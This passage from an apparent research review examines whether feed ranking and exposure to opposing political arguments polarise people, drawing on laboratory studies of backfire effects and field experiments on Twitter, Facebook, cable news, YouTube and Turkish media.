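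Comparisons between users miss the effect of ranking on what people post, because all users draw on the same supply of posts. Suppose that 10 per cent of political posts on a platform are hostile before it introduces ranking. People then learn that hostile posts spread and write more of them, so the share rises to 20 per cent. A chronological feed now contains 20 per cent hostile posts, and a ranked feed contains 30 per cent because ranking favours them. An experiment comparing the two feeds would find a difference of 10 percentage points, but users with the ranked feed see 20 points more hostility than they would if ranking had never existed.

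Ranking can indirectly affect even Twitter's control group, whose members have always had a chronological feed, because they read posts by people who write mainly for users with ranked feeds. Milli and colleagues point out that ranking also affects whom people follow, because users tend to follow accounts that appear in their feeds. The chronological feeds in their study therefore already reflected some of the algorithm's influence.

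This could be why studies that find little short-term persuasion do not rule out larger harm, as Clementson argues. But it also makes the claim hard to test, because no comparison group on the same platform is free of the effect. Researchers would need to compare whole platforms or countries, or the same platform before and after a change, though other things may have changed in the meantime.

A Polish party's social media team estimated that the party had increased the negative share of its posts from 50 to 80 per cent because of Facebook's 2018 change to ranking. The estimate appears in an internal Facebook report from 2019, which *The Wall Street Journal* described in 2021. It is one party's account of its own conduct, and parties have other reasons to post negative content.

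Broader data from the United States suggest that politicians do not always post what attracts the most engagement. *Does User Engagement Shape Congressional Candidates' Issue Agendas on Twitter?* (Ramaswamy and Bailey, 2026) analysed over 3.4 million posts by congressional candidates in the 2020 and 2022 election cycles. Posts about divisive subjects such as guns, abortion and Donald Trump's impeachment attracted much more engagement than posts about the economy, health care and other subjects that voters cared about most. Yet candidates wrote mainly about the voters' priorities, and those who gained the most engagement from divisive subjects were no more likely than others to raise them.

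Ramaswamy and Bailey attribute this partly to diminishing returns, since each further post on a divisive subject brought less extra engagement. They also suggest that accountability to voters restrains candidates. Their findings concern which subjects candidates chose, so candidates could still have become more hostile when writing about health care. Commentators who earn their living from online audiences do not answer to voters, and may have stronger reasons to write whatever the ranking promotes.

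## Survey and laboratory experiments on reading opposing arguments

Platform data show how often people encounter the other side's posts, but researchers can't easily use them to separate the effect of a post from the kind of person who reads it. Experimenters can separate the two by giving arguments to randomly chosen people and asking everyone the same questions afterwards. For decades, many researchers believed, mostly on the basis of weakly designed studies, that such experiments had shown that opposing evidence backfires.

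The suspicion that opposing arguments can backfire is older than the experiments. Paul Lazarsfeld and colleagues followed voters through the 1940 US presidential campaign and noticed a few who resented what they read or heard and moved in the opposite direction.

### The Stanford capital punishment study

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) reported the classic experiment in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with strong and consistent views on capital punishment, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies of whether the death penalty deters murder, one that found a deterrent effect and one that found the opposite. One study compared murder rates before and after states adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers varied which method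 went with which result and which result came first.

Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, describe what each student did for each study:

1. Read a card with the result, then report on a scale from −8 to +8 how it had changed their view of capital punishment and their belief that it deters murder.
2. Read about the method, along with criticisms of it, and rate how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was.
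3. Write a short explanation of the ratings.
4. Report again how their views had changed.

Supporters of the death penalty rated the study that found deterrence 3.2 points more convincing than the other study, while opponents rated it 2.2 points less convincing. Lord and colleagues called this biased assimilation, which Dandekar and colleagues later built into their model. After reading both studies, supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points further against it.

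Supporters and opponents moved in opposite directions only after reading each study's details and criticisms. After reading the result cards alone, both groups reported moving towards whichever result they had just read. The deterrence finding moved supporters by 1.3 points and opponents by 0.4, and the contrary finding moved supporters by −0.7 and opponents by −0.9.

The main weakness is that the students estimated how much their own views had changed. A firm supporter who is asked "how has your view changed?" may answer "more in favour" simply to express support. The experiment also had no control group, because everyone read one study on each side.

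In four studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) again found polarisation in people's self-reported changes in attitude to capital punishment. But according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared attitudes measured before and after has found it. Kuhn and Lao (1996) conclude in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* that mixed evidence does make some moderates more extreme, but infrequently, and that researchers should not confuse this with neutral people forming an opinion for the first time.

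Guess and Coppock also repeated the original procedure with 118 people online in 2014. Supporters reported moving 2.6 points in favour and opponents 3.1 points against, a larger divergence than in the 1979 Stanford study. The 1979 result is therefore easy to reproduce, and the dispute is about what it measures.

### Motivated reasoning

Many psychologists explain biased assimilation by motivated reasoning. In this theory, people want to be accurate but also want to reach particular conclusions, and when the second goal is stronger, they interpret the evidence to support the conclusion they want. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) found that people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and judged them weaker.

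*Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) brought the theory into political science. In one study, students rated four arguments for gun control and four against. They rated arguments for their own side higher, spent longer reading opposing arguments, and put more effort into criticising them. In another study, students chose what to read from four labelled sources: the two main parties, the National Rifle Association and Citizens Against Handguns. They mostly chose sources that agreed with them. Taber and Lodge found that students' attitudes were more extreme afterwards than before, and concluded that balanced information polarises people.

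In a draft of the book *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2019) accepts the evidence on ratings and choices but rejects this conclusion. The students were offered a balanced set of sources but read an unbalanced selection from it. If every argument moves its reader 0.1 points towards its own side, a gun control supporter who reads six arguments for and two against ends up 0.4 points more in favour, even though the two opposing arguments moderated their view. Selective exposure would then have caused the polarisation, and reading more opposing arguments would have reduced it. If the opposing arguments had backfired, reading more of them would have increased it.

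In 2010, David Redlawsk and colleagues randomly assigned how much opposing information people received. Small amounts had no detectable effect, and larger amounts moved people towards the information. The researchers suggested that motivated reasoners resist until they reach a tipping point. Coppock thinks a simpler explanation fits equally well, in which people always move towards the information but small amounts move them too little to detect.

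### Corrections that seemed to backfire

The term "backfire effect" became widely known through a 2010 paper by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. Participants read a mock news article suggesting that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 US invasion, and some also read a correction. Conservatives who read the correction became more convinced that the weapons had existed. According to the Graph Paper Diaries blog post *5 Things You Should Know About the "Backfire Effect"*, the participants were 130 students, about a quarter of them conservative. The finding therefore depended on roughly 33 people, split between those who saw the correction and those who did not.

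Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, looked for the same reaction on a much larger scale. Their first version tested 36 topics on more than 8,100 people. The correction backfired on only one topic, weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, and that effect disappeared when they reworded the question. The final version covered 52 topics and more than 10,100 people, and no correction backfired. Partisanship still affected responses, and the researchers told the journalism institute Poynter (2016) that people were especially willing to accept a correction that contradicted the other side.

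Some evidence of backfire remains. Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues reported in 2014 that correcting a myth about vaccines made people who distrusted vaccines less willing to vaccinate, and a 2015 study of the flu vaccine found the same. Both results concern people's intentions rather than whether they vaccinated.

People's factual beliefs, policy opinions and feelings can also change separately. In 2019 Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood published experiments in which corrections of Donald Trump's claims made his supporters better informed but no less favourable to him. Wood and Porter's results therefore show that people accept facts from the other side, but not that these facts moderate their politics.

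### Randomising the evidence

Guess and Coppock ran three experiments that dealt with the faults of the 1979 design. They recorded participants' opinions in advance, randomly assigned them evidence for or against a policy, and then asked about the policy itself. They estimated effects separately for initial supporters and opponents. Evidence for a policy would count as backfiring if it lowered support among opponents.

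The first experiment surveyed a representative sample of 2,122 Americans in June 2016, days after a mass shooting in Orlando. Participants saw graphs from an invented study linking strict gun laws to either fewer or more gun deaths, or saw no graphs. An index of opinions on specific gun policies hardly changed in any group. But evidence against stricter gun laws reduced support on the general question by 7 or 8 percentage points among people who had favoured such laws, the group expected to resist the evidence most.

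In the second, 1,169 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, watched pairs of videos about the federal minimum wage. They then wrote down what they thought the wage should be. The table compares the answers of people who saw two videos on the same side with those of people who saw one on each side.

| | Initial opponents | Moderates | Initial supporters |
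|---|---|---|---|
| Two videos for a higher minimum wage | +$0.60 | +$1.51 | +$1.40 |
| Two videos against it | −$0.70 | −$0.93 | −$1.70 |

The third experiment was also about capital punishment and had 686 participants, according to the corrected count in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*. Each participant read two studies, each of which supported deterrence, contradicted it or was inconclusive. People who read two supporting studies believed in deterrence more strongly than those who read two contradicting ones, by about one point on a seven-point scale, whichever side they had started on. The effect on opinions of the death penalty itself was less even, at 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents. People may accept a factual claim without giving it much weight in their view of the policy. Many opponents of execution, for instance, would oppose it even if it deterred murder.

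This experiment also allows a fair test of the 1979 hypothesis that mixed evidence pushes supporters and opponents apart, because some participants read one study on each side and others read two inconclusive ones. Mixed evidence instead raised belief in deterrence by 0.28 points among supporters and 0.30 among opponents, although the estimate for supporters alone was not statistically significant.

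Across the three experiments, 23 of the 24 main estimates were in the direction of the evidence, and the exception was tiny. Eleven were statistically significant. However, Guess and Coppock acknowledge that an average can hide individuals who move away from the evidence. If some people did so while most moved towards it, opinions should have become more spread out. The spread did not increase in the gun control experiment, and there was no reliable sign of an increase in the capital punishment experiment. In the minimum wage experiment, one pair of opposing videos did increase the spread, from a standard deviation of $2.77 among people who saw neutral videos to $4.28. That could mean that some people moved away from the evidence, or only that some moved further than others in the same direction.

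### Moving in parallel

Coppock's 2021 draft of *Persuasion in Parallel* concludes from these and many other experiments that groups that disagree tend to change their opinions in the same direction, and by similar amounts, when they read the same information. A newspaper article, advertisement or research summary typically changes opinion by about 5 percentage points, or 0.1 SD, and between a third and a half of that effect remains ten days later. On these figures, effects on policy opinions last longer than effects on feelings about the other party, since treatments for partisan animosity lost about three-quarters of their effect within a week.

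Whether parallel movement narrows the gap between two groups depends on what each group reads. Suppose 70 per cent of Blue voters and 30 per cent of Red voters support the wind farm, the parties are the same size, and any article moves support among its readers 5 percentage points towards the position it argues for.

| What people read | Blue support | Red support | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
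| Nothing | 70% | 30% | 50% | 40 |
| Everyone reads the case for | 75% | 35% | 55% | 40 |
| Everyone reads both cases | 70% | 30% | 50% | 40 |
| Each party reads its own side's case | 75% | 25% | 50% | 50 |
| Each party reads the other side's case | 65% | 35% | 50% | 30 |

An article that everyone reads shifts average opinion but leaves the gap between the parties at 40 points, so a study could find strong persuasion and no change in polarisation. The gap narrows only if the parties read different articles, each making the other side's case. Parallel persuasion is therefore compatible with worries about filter bubbles, because if readers respond alike to the same articles, a feed that gives each party articles supporting its own side will widen the gap.

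The shifts in opinion are also only approximately parallel. Coppock and two colleagues had people read a *Wall Street Journal* article by Rand Paul, a Republican senator, in favour of a flat income tax. Among 860 people on Mechanical Turk, it raised support on a seven-point scale by 1.13 points for Republicans and 0.54 for Democrats. Both parties moved towards Paul's position on average, but the gap between them, which had been just over a point, grew by about 0.6. In a sample of 518 policy professionals, support rose by 0.52 for Republicans and 0.29 for Democrats. Coppock considers such differences in size mild compared with the shared direction, but they are as important as the direction in judging whether an article polarises opinion.

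Opinion polls show the same thing over longer periods. Between 2001 and 2019, support for same-sex marriage in the US rose by 28 percentage points among Democrats and 16 among Republicans, so the gap between the parties widened even though both moved in the same direction. On abortion, they have moved in opposite directions since the 1980s. Polls cannot show how much of this is persuasion, since people also change parties.

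Coppock excludes group cues from the theory. These are messages that show which side supports a policy, and they can move the two sides in opposite directions. Learning that Republicans in Congress back a bill, for example, usually raises support among Republican voters and lowers it among Democrats. Experimenters can remove most such cues from a research summary, but a post in a feed shows its author's name and often their allegiance. A Red politician's argument for a policy could therefore move Blue readers towards it while the politician's identity moves them away.

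### Judging evidence to be weak and still learning from it

People can dismiss opposing evidence and still move towards it. Gerber and Green (1999), in *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, used a formal model to work out when such patterns are consistent with unbiased learning by Bayes' rule.

A Blue voter thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the wind farm would harm local birds. A study is under way, and the voter gives it a 50 per cent chance of being sound. A sound study would find the truth, while an unsound one would report harm half the time regardless. The study then reports harm. By Bayes' rule,

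P(study is sound) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.10 / 0.35 = 29%

P(harm is real) = 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.35 = 0.15 / 0.35 = 43%

The voter now trusts the study less, because it reported something unlikely, but is more than twice as worried about the birds. A Red voter who started at 80 per cent would trust the study more, at 62 per cent, and become 92 per cent sure of harm. If a researcher asked the two voters to rate the study, they would disagree about its quality, as the Stanford students did, even though both moved towards its result.

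Readers who completely distrust a source barely change their beliefs in response to it. Coppock imagines climate sceptics who put the chance of global warming at 1 per cent and think scientists would be 99 per cent likely to report it if it were real and 98 per cent likely if it were not. A new report raises their belief to 1.01 per cent. Bayes' rule even allows for a backfire effect if readers think a source is more likely to make a claim when it is false than when it is true. The experiments can therefore show only that most people do not take opposing evidence as a reason to hold their existing view more strongly, not that they reason well.

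People can also dislike the person who persuades them. In another of Coppock's invented examples, a progressive argues with an uncle about immigration over Thanksgiving dinner. The progressive's support for extra border security rises from 20 to 25 out of 100, while their liking for the uncle falls from 90 to 8. Most experiments on reading arguments measure changes in people's views on the issue but not in their feelings towards the person arguing, so they provide little evidence about affective polarisation.

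### Conversations across party lines

Researchers who study conversations have paid more attention to feelings. For *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization* (2022), Erik Santoro and David Broockman paired strangers from opposing American parties for video calls. Talking about their idea of a perfect day made people much less hostile to the other party, but the effect faded over the following months. In a second experiment, some pairs instead discussed their disagreements, such as why each supported their own party, and this had no effect on hostility.

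Aidan Combs and colleagues had more success with contentious subjects in *Reducing political polarization in the United States with a mobile chat platform* (2023). They paid Democrats and Republicans to discuss a divisive policy with an anonymous opponent by text message, while a placebo group wrote an essay using the same prompts. People who had the conversation became less polarised than those who wrote alone, and the reduction was greater after more civil exchanges. The researchers did not randomise civility, so friendlier participants may have both written more politely and changed more.

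The two teams used different media, instructions and comparison groups, so it is hard to tell why disagreement helped in one setting and had no effect in the other. Anonymity could have made disagreement less awkward. In both studies, participants had agreed to spend time with one stranger who was expected to reply, unlike users who come across an opponent's post written for thousands of supporters. The perfect-day calls suggest that contact can reduce affective polarisation without an exchange of opposing views.

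### When people choose what to read

Most of the experiments on arguments assigned people something to read and tested them within minutes. Outside a study, many would have chosen something else. Guess and Coppock note research showing that many people, given the choice, watch entertainment instead of news, whether friendly or hostile to their views.

The average effect of forced reading can therefore overstate or understate the effect on people who choose to read an article in a feed. Suppose an opposing article moves curious readers by 5 points and reluctant ones by 1, and a fifth of the public is curious. An experiment that makes everyone read it would find an average effect of 1.8 points. If only the curious chose to read it, those readers would move by 5 points and the public as a whole by an average of 1. If the article instead moved curious readers by 1 point and reluctant ones by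 5, the experiment would find an average of 4.2 points, but free choice would move readers by 1 point and the public by an average of 0.2.

In *Persuading the Enemy* (2019), Justin de Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues asked people which partisan media they preferred, then let a random subset choose what to watch and assigned programmes to the rest. They found that partisan media could polarise both regular viewers and people who would not have chosen it, while media from the opposing side might reduce existing divisions. The experiment covered only a short period, however, and people who see irritating posts every day may learn to scroll past them or unfollow their authors.

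Guess and Coppock used polished videos and fairly dry research summaries, such as a comparison of murder rates in neighbouring states. They suspect that opinions might diverge where opponents routinely insult each other. The hostile ranked feeds that Milli and colleagues collected from Twitter are closer to that setting than to the material Guess and Coppock used.

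## Field experiments that add opposing views to people's media diet

In field experiments, researchers change what people see in their feeds, in their browsers or on television for weeks or months, then survey them. Participants can usually ignore the new material, as they could outside a study, so the results come closer to showing what would happen if opposing views became easier to find.

In an early experiment, Alan Gerber, Dean Karlan and Daniel Bergan randomly gave people subscriptions to *The Washington Post* or the more conservative *Washington Times*. Their 2009 paper reported no effect on opinions, though Levy notes that the sample was relatively small. Two later experiments on social media, carried out within months of each other, seem to conflict. In one, seeing opposing views made Republicans more conservative, and in the other it made people slightly less hostile to the opposing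 party.

### Paying Twitter users to follow the other side

In October 2017, Bail, Argyle and colleagues surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week (*Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, 2018). Participants rated ten statements about policy on a seven-point scale, which gave each person a score from liberal to conservative.

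A week later, the researchers offered a random group within each party $11 to follow a Twitter bot for a month. They said it would retweet 24 messages a day but did not say what the messages would be about. Republicans received a liberal bot and Democrats a conservative one. The bots drew these messages from 4,176 accounts belonging to politicians, opinion leaders, media organisations and non-profit groups.

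About 65 per cent of the Democrats and 57 per cent of the Republicans accepted. The researchers paid them up to $18 more for weekly quizzes about the tweets. They also had the bot post a picture of an animal twice a day and deleted the picture before the quiz. Half of the people asked to identify the animal could do so.

The table gives the estimated change in opinion, with the number of people in each group in brackets. Positive numbers mean more conservative.

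| | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone offered the bot | +0.12 (316) | −0.02 (416) |
| Followed the bot throughout | +0.19 (181) | −0.04 (271) |
| Answered some quiz questions correctly | +0.31 (121) | −0.05 (211) |
| Answered all quiz questions correctly | +0.60 (53) | −0.14 (66) |

The first row shows intention-to-treat effects. Republicans who received the offer were 0.12 points (0.11 SD) more conservative afterwards than those who did not (p = 0.008). The change among Democrats was indistinguishable from zero. The scale measures opinions on policy, so the result concerns issue polarisation and not how participants felt about the other party.

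The estimate of 0.60 points depends on only 53 people and on the strong assumption that the whole change took place among them. It is a complier effect, which is roughly the average effect on all 316 Republicans divided by the share who complied. An average of 0.12 points across 316 people is about 38 points in total. Dividing that total among the 181 who followed the bot throughout gives 0.21 points each, while dividing it among only the 53 who answered every question gives 0.72. The published estimates are slightly lower, probably because the statistical models adjust for other characteristics.

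The calculation for the 53 is valid only if the bot had no effect on anyone else, including the 121 Republicans who answered some questions correctly and presumably read some of the tweets. The estimate of 0.31 for those 121 is valid only if the bot had no effect on the 53 most attentive readers. The two estimates cannot both be right, since together they imply nearly twice the total change. The numbers in the table would rise even if every follower had moved by the same amount, because each comes from dividing by a smaller share, so they are not evidence that people who read more tweets moved further.

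Before the experiment, Bail and colleagues predicted that backfire effects would be more likely among conservatives. They estimated that members of both parties moved away from the bot's politics, but only the Republican shift was statistically significant. This does not establish that the parties differ. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the two estimates differ by 0.10 points, with a margin of error of about the same size.

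The researchers could not identify why Republicans moved to the right. Further analyses made them confident that the cause was not participants' awareness of being studied, more extreme messages from one of the bots, or differences in social media use by age. However, they could not rule out that more political content of any kind would have had the same effect. Republicans may also have reacted to seeing more messages from women and members of ethnic minorities, which the liberal bot retweeted, or resented hearing from political elites.

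### Offering news outlets on Facebook

Levy's experiment was closer to ordinary use of a platform. In February and March 2018, Levy recruited 37,494 Americans through Facebook advertisements. Levy offered some of them up to four liberal outlets, such as HuffPost and *The New York Times*, others up to four conservative outlets, such as Fox News and *The Wall Street Journal*, and the rest none. People subscribed by clicking Facebook's usual "Like Page" button, without payment or later reminders. About two months later, 17,635 of the recruits answered a second survey.

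Offering people opposing outlets rather than like-minded ones lowered an index of affective polarisation by 0.03 SD, and by 0.06 SD among people who subscribed because of the offer. The index combined the feeling thermometer with four other questions, and the effect was largest on the question of whether people found it difficult to see things from the other party's point of view. The 0.58-degree effect on the thermometer alone, cited earlier, is significant only at the 10 per cent level.

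Most of the difference seems to have come from people offered opposing outlets, who became less negative about the opposing party, rather than from people offered like-minded ones. This is less certain because it relies on a comparison with the control group, which had a lower dropout rate. When Levy allowed for the largest bias that the unequal dropout could have caused, the range of possible effects included zero.

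The outlets' slant hardly changed people's policy opinions. Levy asked twenty questions about issues and politicians in the news, such as new tariffs and the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election, and estimated an effect of 0.005 standard deviations. Even at the upper end of the margin of error, the effect was only 0.8 per cent of the gap between liberals and conservatives. Levy analysed the two groups separately and found no sign that a backfire effect in some people had cancelled out persuasion in others.

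Participants did not learn noticeably more facts. They also did not come to see the opposing party as less extreme, although such a change is one common explanation of how contact reduces hostility. Levy suggests that they learned some of the party's arguments and so understood why its supporters held their positions, but did not find the arguments important enough to change their own minds.

A browser extension installed by 1,835 participants recorded what they saw on their computers. In the two weeks after the offer, the control group saw an average of 2,335 Facebook posts, including 266 from leading news outlets. Participants offered like-minded outlets saw an average of 64 more posts from those outlets, while those offered opposing outlets saw only 31 more. Even so, the group offered opposing outlets visited those outlets' websites 79 per cent more often, up from 1.7 visits to about 3.

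People were less willing to subscribe to opposing outlets (48 per cent accepted at least one, against 59 per cent for like-minded outlets), but this does not seem enough to explain a twofold difference in posts. Levy separated the possible causes with a simple formula:

posts seen from an outlet = subscription × outlet's share of the feed × total posts seen

Subscription is 1 for people who subscribed and 0 for everyone else. The largest part of the gap came from the outlet's share of the feed, which Facebook's algorithm determines. Among people who had subscribed, Facebook gave opposing outlets a smaller share than like-minded ones. The algorithm could do this without taking anyone's politics into account, because people's past clicks and contacts would lead it to predict less engagement with opposing outlets. The gap grew slightly over time, which suggests that the algorithm was learning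 from how people responded to the new posts.

This filtering effect is larger than the one percentage point that Bakshy and colleagues found for news shared by friends. The difference may be due to who subscribes. In Levy's control group, the posts people saw were no more like-minded than the pages they followed. People who follow an opposing outlet unprompted are probably interested in it and click on what it posts, so the algorithm keeps showing them its posts. Levy's offers also brought in people with less interest, whose subscriptions had less effect on what they saw.

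Levy estimated from these data that a feed with equal amounts of news from each side would narrow the thermometer gap by 3.9 degrees. A feed that matched the less balanced mix of news sites people already visit outside Facebook would narrow it by only 0.2 to 0.6 degrees.

### Hours of CNN and the most partisan websites

David Broockman and Joshua Kalla gave people far more opposing news. They used television viewing records to find registered voters who watched Fox News regularly and CNN for less than 30 minutes a month. According to CJR (2022), the recruits said they watched about 14 hours of Fox a week, and 92 per cent identified as Republicans. *Changing the channel*, in Yale Alumni Magazine, reports that the researchers paid 304 of these viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN instead of Fox in September 2020, while 459 others kept their usual habits. The paid viewers averaged 5.8 hours of CNN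 a week, or about 25 hours over the month, and took regular quizzes on what they had seen.

*Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, a summary of the version published in 2025, reports that these viewers learned about the topics CNN covered and became more moderate on them. Broockman and Kalla told Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight* that they attribute this to "partisan coverage filtering". Each network reports information that helps its side and leaves out information that does not, so viewers who switch channels encounter facts as well as opinions that are new to them.

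Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues (2025) note in *Polarization and Exposure to Cross-Partisan Media in an Electoral Autocracy* that the effects faded after two months, and that the experiment changed neither broader attitudes nor affective polarisation. Because participants watched CNN in place of Fox, the experiment cannot show whether the effects came from hearing more from the other side, hearing less from their own, or both. Only Fox viewers took part, so their move towards the centre was also a move to the left. To find out whether opposing television moderates both sides, researchers would also have to pay CNN viewers to watch Fox.

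People might react worse to opposing sources more extreme than CNN, which is a mainstream network. In *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side*, Casas, Menchen-Trevino and Wojcieszak (2022) designed an experiment in which backfire effects should appear if they are common. Every other day for twelve days, they asked liberals to read a political article on Breitbart, The American Spectator or The Blaze, and conservatives to read one on Mother Jones, Democracy Now or The Nation. Participants chose the article, pasted in its address and wrote a short reaction. Between 65 and 70 per cent of the 639 people in the treatment group fully complied with each task, and browsing records show that they spent an average of 2 minutes 40 seconds on the articles.

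Opinions did not become more extreme on any of the five topics the researchers tested: the economy, climate change, guns, immigration and Donald Trump's presidency. The participants who complied most moderated their views on guns. Participants also felt no colder towards the opposing party. They felt somewhat colder towards people who disagreed with them about particular issues, such as immigration, but these differences were no longer statistically significant when the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested.

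Participants' reactions help explain why so little changed. On average, they rated the sites as fairly moderate. Fewer than half thought the articles contained false or invented information, and fewer than one in ten used uncivil language in their responses. Because they could choose what to read, they may have avoided the articles most likely to anger them. One Democrat chose a piece by the commentator Ben Stein because they liked him, and afterwards reported a little more respect for Trump.

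### Changing defaults and recommendations

*The consequences of online partisan media* (2021), by Andrew Guess and colleagues, describes an experiment that tried to change people's news habits with less effort from participants. It involved 1,037 Americans during the 2018 midterm campaign. For a month, a third were asked to use Fox News as their browser's homepage and another third HuffPost, while the rest changed nothing, according to the University of Illinois' *Partisan media sites may not sway opinions, but erode trust* (2021). The researchers also encouraged the first two groups to follow their assigned outlet on Facebook and subscribe to its newsletters.

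Records of about 19 million web visits show that the intervention changed what people read. After correcting for multiple comparisons, however, Guess and colleagues found little effect on opinions or on feelings towards the parties. Both outlets did reduce trust in the mainstream media, and the reduction was still detectable up to a year later. A study that measured only polarisation would have missed this loss of trust. Together, these results suggest that people can accept a partisan outlet's complaints about other journalists without adopting its views on policy.

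*Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube* (Yu, Haroon and colleagues, 2024) reports an attempt to change YouTube's recommendations. The researchers recruited 2,142 frequent users and had them install a browser extension. For two weeks, the extension played videos from reliable, politically balanced news channels in a hidden tab for some participants, so that YouTube would treat the videos as part of their viewing history. Others saw a banner about the benefits of following the news, with a link to YouTube's news section. The researchers had first tested ways of playing the videos on 8,600 automated accounts that copied real users' histories.

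Unlike the banner, the hidden videos led YouTube to recommend more news, and users watched more of it. The news they watched also became less one-sided, particularly among conservatives, and remained so after the hidden videos stopped. Participants did not spend less time on YouTube, so a company could make a similar change without an obvious commercial loss. The additional news had no detectable effect on affective polarisation, perceived polarisation, the accuracy of people's beliefs or support for democratic norms.

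*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) uses Yu's experiment as a benchmark for simulated users played by language models. It reports that the YouTube intervention increased the share of news in real users' recommendations by 12 percentage points and in their viewing by 16, or about one more news video per active day. The simulated users also engaged with more news when the researchers added it to their feeds. The comparison covers only what people consume, so it does not show that such simulations can predict changes in attitude.

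### Seven months of opposing news in Türkiye

All these experiments took place in the United States and lasted only weeks or a couple of months. Bowles and colleagues ran a longer one in Türkiye in 2021 and 2022, with 4,720 participants. They describe the country as an electoral autocracy, meaning that it holds elections but limits political competition, and say the government has gained control of most large news outlets. They assigned most treated participants to an outlet from the other side. Supporters of the ruling party, the AKP, were assigned an anti-government outlet, and its opponents a pro-government one.

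For seven months, participants followed the outlet on social media and received its main headlines once a week through an app. They could also win rewards in monthly quizzes about its stories. Their consumption of such outlets rose and remained higher for at least a year after the rewards ended.

People's party preferences moved towards the side of the outlets they read. Anti-government outlets lowered warmth towards the AKP by 0.14 points on a five-point scale and intentions to vote for it by 6 percentage points. Pro-government outlets raised warmth by 0.19 points and voting intentions by 5 percentage points. A year later, only the pro-government outlets still had an effect on attitudes to the parties. Bowles and colleagues attribute this partly to the wider range of subjects the pro-government outlets covered, which made them more useful and entertaining to readers.

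These shifts brought participants closer together, since they had started on opposite sides. But among less committed partisans, exposure to pro-government outlets lowered support for democratic principles by 0.15 SD. Where one side controls most of the media, encouraging everyone to read outlets from the opposing side can mainly help the side in control.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to trace their conflicting results to a single cause.

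| Study | Material | Dose | Payment | Opinions | Affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail and colleagues | Retweets from politicians, commentators and organisations | 24 tweets a day for a month | $11, plus up to $18 for quizzes | Republicans moved away from the content | Not the main outcome |
| Levy | News outlets' Facebook pages | About 31 more posts in two weeks | None for subscribing | No detectable change | Slightly lower |
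| Broockman and Kalla | CNN instead of Fox | About 25 hours in a month | $15 an hour | More moderate on topics covered | No reduction |
| Casas and colleagues | Very partisan news sites | Six articles in twelve days | Yes | No polarisation | No reliable change |
| *The consequences of online partisan media* | Fox News or HuffPost as homepage | One month | Yes | Little change | Little change |
| Yu and colleagues | Balanced news on YouTube | About one more news video per active day | None for watching news | Policy opinions not tested | No detectable change |
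| Bowles and colleagues | Turkish news outlets | Seven months | Quiz rewards | Moved towards the outlet's side | Lower at four months, not at seven |

Bail and colleagues found a change in policy views, while Levy found less hostility towards the other party. These results are partly compatible, because a person could become more conservative and less hostile at the same time. The two experiments still disagree about opinions, because Levy found no backfire among conservatives in a much larger sample.

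Sample size may also explain why other researchers did not find the reduction in hostility that Levy did. Detecting an effect as small as Levy's (0.03 SD) takes thousands of people per group, even with a good baseline survey. Guess and colleagues had about 350 people in each group, and Casas and colleagues had 784 people complete their final survey. Yu and colleagues measured attitudes only after the intervention, among at most 2,142 people. All three teams could have missed an effect that small. Casas and colleagues could also easily have missed a backfire effect of 0.11 SD confined to conservatives, since only 247 of the people they assigned to read opposing sites were conservative.

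Levy suggests that politicians and commentators from the other side may upset people more than news outlets do. This fits Coppock's view that a message showing which side supports a policy can push opponents away, and the results of Casas and colleagues, whose participants read news articles from extreme sites without reacting against them. But the Democrats in Bail's experiment also received messages from opposing elites, and their opinions barely changed, so the type of source alone cannot explain why Republicans responded differently. None of these researchers tested the explanation directly by varying only the type of source.

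The amount of opposing content people saw does not explain the backfire effect. If large amounts drove people away, the Fox viewers who watched 25 hours of CNN should have reacted most strongly, but they moved towards its coverage. The amount may help explain why only some experiments persuaded people. Participants in Casas's experiment spent about 16 minutes in total on their six articles, and the posts added in Levy's experiment made up little more than 1 per cent of what people saw on Facebook. The experiments also measured opinions differently. Broockman and Kalla asked about the subjects CNN had covered, where any change would be easiest to find, whereas Bail and colleagues used a general scale.

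Payment alone does not explain the backlash in Bail and colleagues' experiment either, since Broockman and Kalla paid their participants much more. What people agreed to may matter more. Levy's participants saw the names of the outlets before subscribing and could ignore the posts, and those in Casas's experiment picked their own articles. Bail's participants agreed to follow an account without knowing its politics and would lose money if they stopped. According to Levy, they also had to switch off Twitter's ranking algorithm, which might have hidden tweets they disliked. The experiment may therefore have reached people who normally avoid opposing views, and they may be the ones who react against them. If so, the result is a reason for caution about feeds that impose opposing views, but weaker evidence about the effect of offering them.

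The backfire effect in Bail's experiment may also be smaller than estimated. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Republicans runs from about 0.03 to 0.21 points. With the experiment's sample size, an estimate had to reach about 0.09 points to be statistically significant, so if the true effect is smaller than that, any significant estimate exaggerates it. An effect near the lower end of the interval would be much easier to reconcile with the experiments that found no backfire.

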